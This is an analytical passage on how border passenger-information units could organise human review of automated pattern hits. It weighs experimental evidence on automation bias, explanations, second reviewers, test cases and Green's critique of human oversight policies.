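A passenger information unit can change what its reviewers see, the order in which they see it and how much work each answer takes, though it can't make couriers more common. Researchers have tested many changes to how reviews are organised, but mostly on people doing other jobs.

A new procedure can make reviewers less willing to confirm any hit, or it can improve their ability to tell true hits from false ones, which is measured by d′. Only the second change can reduce both the false hits they confirm and the true hits they reject. An experiment that reports only how often people followed wrong advice doesn't show which change occurred.

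### Deciding before seeing the machine's answer

People who have already written down their own answer can compare it with the machine's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested whether this helps. They showed pictures of meals to 199 online workers, who had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI, which was right three times in four, suggested a replacement and gave reasons. Some participants saw the suggestion at once. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before they saw it.

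When the AI had picked the wrong ingredient, people who saw its suggestion at once accepted that choice 64% of the time, compared with 48% in the three slower designs. The slower designs raised the share who found the right ingredient from 8% to 27%, still below the 49% among people with no AI. The three slower designs worked about equally well, and participants found them more complex to use.

Across all the questions, however, the slower designs made almost no difference to accuracy (57% of answers were right, against 56%). Participants must therefore have done slightly worse when the AI was right, by roughly five percentage points on these figures. Much of the effect seems to have been that participants were more reluctant to agree with the AI.

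That trade-off would look better at a border, where most pattern hits are probably false. In the invented example of 80 true hits and 10,000 false ones, confirming five percentage points fewer true hits and 16 points fewer false hits would miss four more couriers but spare 1,600 innocent passengers. These figures assume that the percentages carry over to border checks, which nobody has shown.

Professionals were less affected by whether they saw the AI's output before or after making their own judgement. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 kinds of abnormality in X-rays of 40 dogs. Eleven saw the AI's flags from the start, and eight saw them only after recording their own findings. About half of the flags were false alarms, so the task was closer to border work than most. Those who saw the flags from the start agreed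 with 71% of them, while those who recorded their findings first agreed with 65%. For abnormalities that needed urgent care, the gap was only two percentage points.

Deciding first took no measurable extra time, with both groups averaging just over three minutes per image. It also hardly changed accuracy, which was 90%, against 91% for those who saw the flags at once. The radiologists who had decided first rarely changed their minds. They revised 70 of 10,560 findings, about 5% of the number on which they had disagreed with the AI. When they disagreed with it, they were less likely to want a colleague's opinion. With so few participants, some of these differences could be due to chance.

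Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, found a clearer benefit from judging first. Lay people in Spain judged from witness statements whether defendants were guilty, and they were less accurate when they saw a wrong AI assessment before making their own judgment than when they saw it afterwards.

Wrong advice can make people less accurate even when they see it after making their own assessment. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people interpreted X-rays and then saw an AI's interpretation. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong, or by 9.6 points among students. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, pathologists moved their estimates on average about halfway towards the AI's, whether or not this improved the estimate.

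A PNR reviewer can't judge a file entirely independently of the program, because she knows it has flagged every file in her queue. Her office could hide the criteria that produced the hit until she has noted what looks suspicious in the booking and what looks innocent. It could also add to the queue invented bookings that fit no criteria, so that a file's presence there would no longer count against the passenger.

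*Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes a similar procedure for accountants, who would record an estimate, their evidence and their confidence before seeing the AI's answer. It leaves open whether this would reduce harmful reliance on the AI or merely make people stick to their own mistakes.

### Showing the reasons for a hit

The CJEU's argument against opaque systems depends on the assumption that a reviewer can judge a hit better if they know why the program flagged the traveller. Experiments give that assumption only limited support.

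Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, had online workers judge whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or answer questions from the American law school admission test. About 100 people worked under each set of conditions. Some saw the AI's answer and its confidence in that answer, while others also saw an explanation, such as the words in the review that most influenced the AI.

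People were more accurate when they worked with the AI. On the beer reviews, people who saw only its answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, compared with 82% for people alone and 84% for the AI alone. Adding an explanation made no real difference (88%). On the beer reviews and the law questions, explanations raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. People seem to have treated the explanation as another reason to accept the AI's answer when they should have been checking it.

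One version also highlighted the strongest evidence against the AI's answer whenever the AI was unsure. Participants then agreed with its uncertain answers less often, although their overall accuracy didn't improve significantly. A passenger unit could do something similar by listing the features that dispel suspicion next to those that raise it. German law already requires every pattern to include both kinds of feature.

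Reviewers still need to see the reasons eventually, so that they know what to check. But they may mistake "cash payment, late booking, short stay" for a finding. The screen could instead present each feature as a question, such as "Who entered the payment as cash?" or "When did the passenger first reserve a seat?" This wording is a suggestion, and a unit would have to test it.

A different kind of explanation, one that shows the system's bias, may help reduce discrimination. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) compared parole decisions that people made alone, with an AI, and with an AI whose bias was shown on screen as they decided. The display made the decisions fairer. By contrast, the general warning in the Joint Research Centre's experiment had no measurable effect. A reviewer would need the same kind of display, with figures on which travellers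 each criterion tends to flag.

### Information the program did not have

Giving reviewers extra information is the most promising change in principle, because it can improve their judgment without simply making them more suspicious or more lenient. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) explains why with a mathematical model based on the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. If that share is large, a person who doesn't realise it counts the shared evidence twice. For example, a reviewer who already knows that a passenger paid in cash learns nothing new about the passenger from seeing that the program flagged the cash payment.

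Experiments support the same conclusion. *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023) found that background information about the task improved people's results whether or not their AI was accurate, though it took them more mental effort. People without it deferred blindly to an AI they couldn't understand. In related experiments described in *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (2024), such information helped participants work out when and how the AI went wrong. The child-welfare workers who noticed faulty scores also had background information, since they could open the family's records.

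Consulting further sources could clear many more travellers. In the earlier calculation, 3,000 of the 10,000 false hits contained an innocent explanation, which left a perfect reviewer with 7,080 files she couldn't resolve. If airlines' cancellation records explained another 3,000, she would be left with 4,080 and would not have mistakenly cleared any couriers. But with each further source, officials look more closely at people who are nearly all innocent, so the unit needs a legal basis for consulting it and a reason to expect that it will settle cases.

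### Making every answer equally easy

Like the British caseworkers who could accept a recommendation with a click but had to explain a rejection, officials in Catalonia work with a screen that favours agreement. They use a program, RisCanvi, to assess the risk that prisoners will reoffend. According to Agudo and colleagues, the program gives its rating first and then offers one button to confirm it and another to change it, and officials never have to state a judgment of their own. They disagree with the program 3.2% of the time, although only about two in ten of the prisoners it rates as high risk go on to reoffend.

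Making it equally laborious to confirm or dismiss a hit is meant to stop reviewers from agreeing with the system merely to save work. The evidence for this is indirect and comes mainly from the data-labelling experiment, in which people corrected fewer of the AI's errors when a correction took more work. In the invented example, requiring one minute of writing on every hit would add 168 hours a year, or 10%, to the current review time. Requiring it only on confirmations would add about 18 hours, but dismissing a hit would then be easier than confirming it, so reviewers might miss more couriers.

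The screen should also offer "I can't tell" as an answer, alongside "confirm" and "reject". *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports an experiment in which 35% of answers were "I don't know" when people had no advice, but only 1% when they had advice from an AI. With money at stake, the figure with advice rose to just 7%. This matters for pattern hits because "I can't tell" is often the honest answer, and its legal consequence is clear, since a unit with no grounds for reasonable suspicion must drop the hit. An official who can only confirm or reject may feel that rejecting means vouching for the passenger.

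### Written reasons and accountability

A reviewer who has to name the fact that supports her suspicion must first look for one. Medicine uses similar techniques, which psychologists call cognitive forcing functions. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) mentions checklists, pauses and a rule that doctors consider an alternative before accepting a diagnosis. It adds that too much interruption can increase people's mental load and make their work worse. The equivalent for a hit would be to have the reviewer write down the most likely innocent explanation and which parts of the booking she checked for it. This would also be a practical way to apply her office's review criteria.

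Some agencies already require written reasons and a supervisor's approval for overrides. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) lists these among the measures that researchers still need to evaluate. The nearest evidence is from the experiments on "I don't know", in which having money at stake made people override the AI more often and answer correctly more often. But those participants earned more for correct answers, and a border office seldom learns whether a reviewer was right. It can hold reviewers to account for their reasons, but a tired official can paste in a stock phrase or have a language model write the reasons. A supervisor who compared a sample of the reasons with the bookings would notice some of this.

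### A second reviewer

If two people must confirm a hit, one person's mistake is not enough to send an innocent passenger to the police. The benefit depends almost entirely on whether the two make different mistakes.

In the invented example, the careful reviewer sends forward 72 couriers and 1,000 innocent people. A second, equally accurate reviewer whose mistakes were independent of hers would cut those numbers to 65 and 100. Nearly 40% of the confirmed matches would then be true, up from 6.7%. The second review would take only 179 more hours, because he would read only the files she had confirmed, but the unit would miss seven more couriers. If he repeated half of her mistakes, 500 innocent people would still go forward, and if he repeated all of them, all 1,000 would.

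Two officials in the same unit are likely to share many mistakes. They have had the same training, they read the same booking with the same wrong entry for "cash", and both have seen that the program matched the passenger to a pattern. Seeing a program's output can also make reviewers' judgements more alike. In the study of veterinary radiologists, Fogliato and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where zero is chance and one is perfect. It was 0.55 among those who saw the AI's flags from the start and 0.49 among those who decided before seeing them. The difference is modest, but it means that agreement between two reviewers who have seen the same hit is weaker confirmation than it appears.

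Two reviewers also risk relying on each other. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, applied a planning template to a hiring example and found that two people could both be assigned to oversee the system without either taking responsibility. They worked this out on paper and did not test it. It would be sensible to withhold the first reviewer's conclusion from the second until the second has recorded his own. It would help more if the second reviewer could consult a source that the first had not used.

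### Inserting test cases

The Dutch data protection authority suggests adding hits with known answers to the queue. An office that does this can measure its reviewers' mistakes, which it can't do from real hits. Airports do something similar with X-ray screeners, by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags.

A unit doesn't need many test cases to measure a reviewer's accuracy. If she correctly confirms 90% of true hits, her score on 100 invented couriers would usually fall between 84 and 96. Adding 100 invented innocent travellers would measure how often she wrongly confirms a hit, and at ten minutes a file, all 200 would take her about 33 hours. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends that clinics record the doctor's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision, and count how often a right answer became a wrong one. A unit could do the same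 with its test cases.

Keeping reviewers attentive would take more work. Adding 500 invented couriers to the 10,080 real hits would take 83 hours and raise the share of apparent targets from 0.8% to between 5% and 6%. That might not be enough, because Wolfe's airport screeners still missed more threats when targets were about that rare.

A test courier can only resemble couriers officials already know about, so a reviewer could score well by learning the stereotype and still miss a real courier who travels differently. Test cases for innocent passengers are easier to get right, because the office can base them on bookings it later found the explanation for.

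### Training, feedback and warnings

Reviewers could also learn from their results. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled more than 100 experiments and found that people working with an AI did worse on average than whichever of the two did better alone. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same data and found that participants had had little chance to learn. A typical experiment had 30 trials in a single session, with no practice and no feedback on whether answers were right. Only ten of the 74 studies they counted gave such feedback.

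When participants received explanations but no feedback, the human and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31 standard deviations. When participants received both, the human and AI together did better by 0.30 standard deviations, but this estimate comes from only 24 results and the true effect could be zero. No study had assigned feedback at random, so the experiments with feedback may also have differed in other ways. Bansal and colleagues told participants after every answer whether it was right, and explanations still brought no improvement over showing the AI's confidence alone.

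Berger and colleagues add that people learn little from late or unreliable feedback. A PNR reviewer rarely learns how a case turned out, but with test cases she would find out promptly and with certainty whether she had made either kind of mistake.

*Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* proposes training doctors with deliberately wrong AI recommendations to make them check the AI's advice. General warnings seem to do this poorly. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, Vicente and Matute (2026) had volunteers classify invented tissue samples with a biased AI. On the cases the AI got wrong, people made errors 32% of the time if they had read a warning, 35% if they hadn't, and 4% if they worked alone.

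The warning helped more when the volunteers later worked without the AI. Those who had been warned made the same kind of error as the AI in 15% of cases, compared with 24% for the others. So people can pick up a program's mistakes and keep making them without it. A reviewer who has handled the cash-payment pattern for a year may come to find cash suspicious in itself, which would make her a poor independent check on that pattern.

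### Limits on caseload

A limit on the number of files is meant to give reviewers time to look beyond the machine's answer. The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* gave the AI's estimate more weight under time pressure. In the meal experiment, a 30-second wait reduced acceptance of wrong suggestions about as much as having to answer before seeing the suggestion. The same wait on every hit in the invented example would take 84 hours a year.

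Because hits arrive in bursts, a useful limit on a reviewer's workload would apply to each hour or shift rather than to the annual average. It would also specify what happens to the remaining files. If they go to the police unread, the reviewer can concentrate on the files she does read, but the other passengers get no individual review. If the unit drops them, it misses couriers. Reserve staff for busy hours would avoid that choice but cost more. A unit should also avoid rewarding speed, since Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can encourage people to accept AI results quickly.

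### Whether better design answers Green's critique

Green, the computer scientist who studied risk scores with Yiling Chen, doubts that any of these measures can make human oversight work as a general safeguard. He examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. Some restrict decisions made solely by machines, some stress the official's discretion, and some require "meaningful" human involvement. All of them rely on people to recognise a program's mistakes.

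Green argues that most of the evidence contradicts this. People often override a program in the wrong cases, and automation bias persists despite training and explicit instructions to check. London police officers judged live facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. He sees a basic contradiction in asking people to check a program that an agency bought because it predicts better than they do.

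He also thinks oversight rules do harm, because they reassure the public about programs agencies shouldn't be using and, when something goes wrong, let managers and suppliers blame the official who made the final decision.

His point about blame applies to borders without much change. The contradiction is weaker there, because a pattern is meant to reduce ten million passengers to some 10,000 files, not to judge individual travellers better than an officer could. The reviewer then does a different job, preferably with different information.

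Berger and colleagues reply more generally that people look incompetent partly because experiments give them no chance to learn. Results from realistic work are also encouraging. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether cases met the requirements for a default judgment, a court ruling against someone who hasn't responded to a claim. They followed some wrong recommendations but caught most of the AI's mistakes, and generally did better than either people or the AI alone. However, these requirements are fairly definite, so the result is more encouraging for identity checks than for patterns.

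The largest review of the evidence partly supports both sides. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to collect 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People with an AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, a medium-sized gain. In the 171 results where the AI was also tested alone, people with an AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone.

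Combinations of a person and an AI did better when each handled different parts of a task, and people gained more when the AI explained its output. These comparisons were exploratory and don't establish what caused the gains. The review also excluded rule-based decision aids, such as programs that check bookings against fixed criteria. The finding on dividing the work is probably the most relevant to a passenger unit, and it is consistent with the case for giving reviewers their own sources.

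*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) reviewed measures meant to make people rely on AI only when they should, and found seven positive results, five negative and six with no explicit effect. An office that picked a measure because it sounded sensible could easily make its reviewers worse at judging when to rely on the risk score.

That record supports Green's proposal. Before an agency relies on people to oversee a program, he wants it to show by experiment that they can, testing lay people first and then practitioners. The agency would publish its case, the public or an elected body would have to approve it, and monitoring would continue afterwards.

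The experiment would be practical for a passenger unit. Testing whether a new screen cuts wrongful confirmations from 10% to 5% would take roughly 430 decisions on invented innocent passengers with each screen, or about 140 hours of reading in total. The unit would need somewhat more decisions than this because one reviewer's decisions resemble each other. It would also need a separate set of invented couriers to check that reviewers don't miss more of them with the new screen.

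Gaube and colleagues offer a framework for assigning oversight tasks. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, and divide it into checking single results, watching the system's behaviour over time and enforcing the rules. In a passenger unit, the reviewer could check single results, an analyst could watch the system's behaviour by comparing the totals, and the data protection officer could enforce the rules. Gaube and colleagues tried the framework on four examples, but it remains a proposal.

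Tests will be less conclusive about discrimination. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that a system's maker, its user and the courts may apply different standards of fairness. Without an agreed right answer, it is hard to show that a program unduly influenced a reviewer. A test can show that the reviewer wrongly confirmed a passenger as the wanted man, but whether a pattern treats a community unfairly is partly a legal question.

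None of the procedural tests in the table below used border staff.

| Feature | Error it addresses | Strength of the evidence | Who took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own judgment first | Accepting false hits | Moderate; smaller effect among professionals and little change in overall accuracy | Lay people, veterinary radiologists |
| Reasons for the hit | Reviewing blindly | Mixed; can increase acceptance of wrong results | Mostly lay people |
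| Figures on the program's bias | Passing on discriminatory hits | Limited; one experiment on parole decisions | People in a simulated parole task |
| Information the program lacked | Both false confirmations and missed targets | Promising, with support from theory and records | Laboratory participants, child-welfare staff |
| Equal effort for every answer | Confirming to save work | Indirect | People labelling data |
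| An "I can't tell" option | Guessing when the file settles nothing | Indirect; AI advice suppressed this answer | Lay people |
| Written reasons | Careless decisions in either direction | Weak; money at stake improved accuracy, which is not the same measure | Lay people |
| Second reviewer | One person's lapses | Calculation; depends on independence | Veterinary radiologists, for agreement only |
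| Known test cases | Unmeasured errors and fading attention | Proposal, supported by calculation | Proposed for clinicians |
| Feedback on outcomes | Both false confirmations and missed targets | Suggestive; a correlation across studies | Mixed groups |
| Warnings about errors | Following the program and absorbing its bias | Small effect at once, larger afterwards | Lay people |
| Caseload limit or enforced pause | Relying on the machine under time pressure | Limited | Pathologists for time pressure, lay people for the pause |
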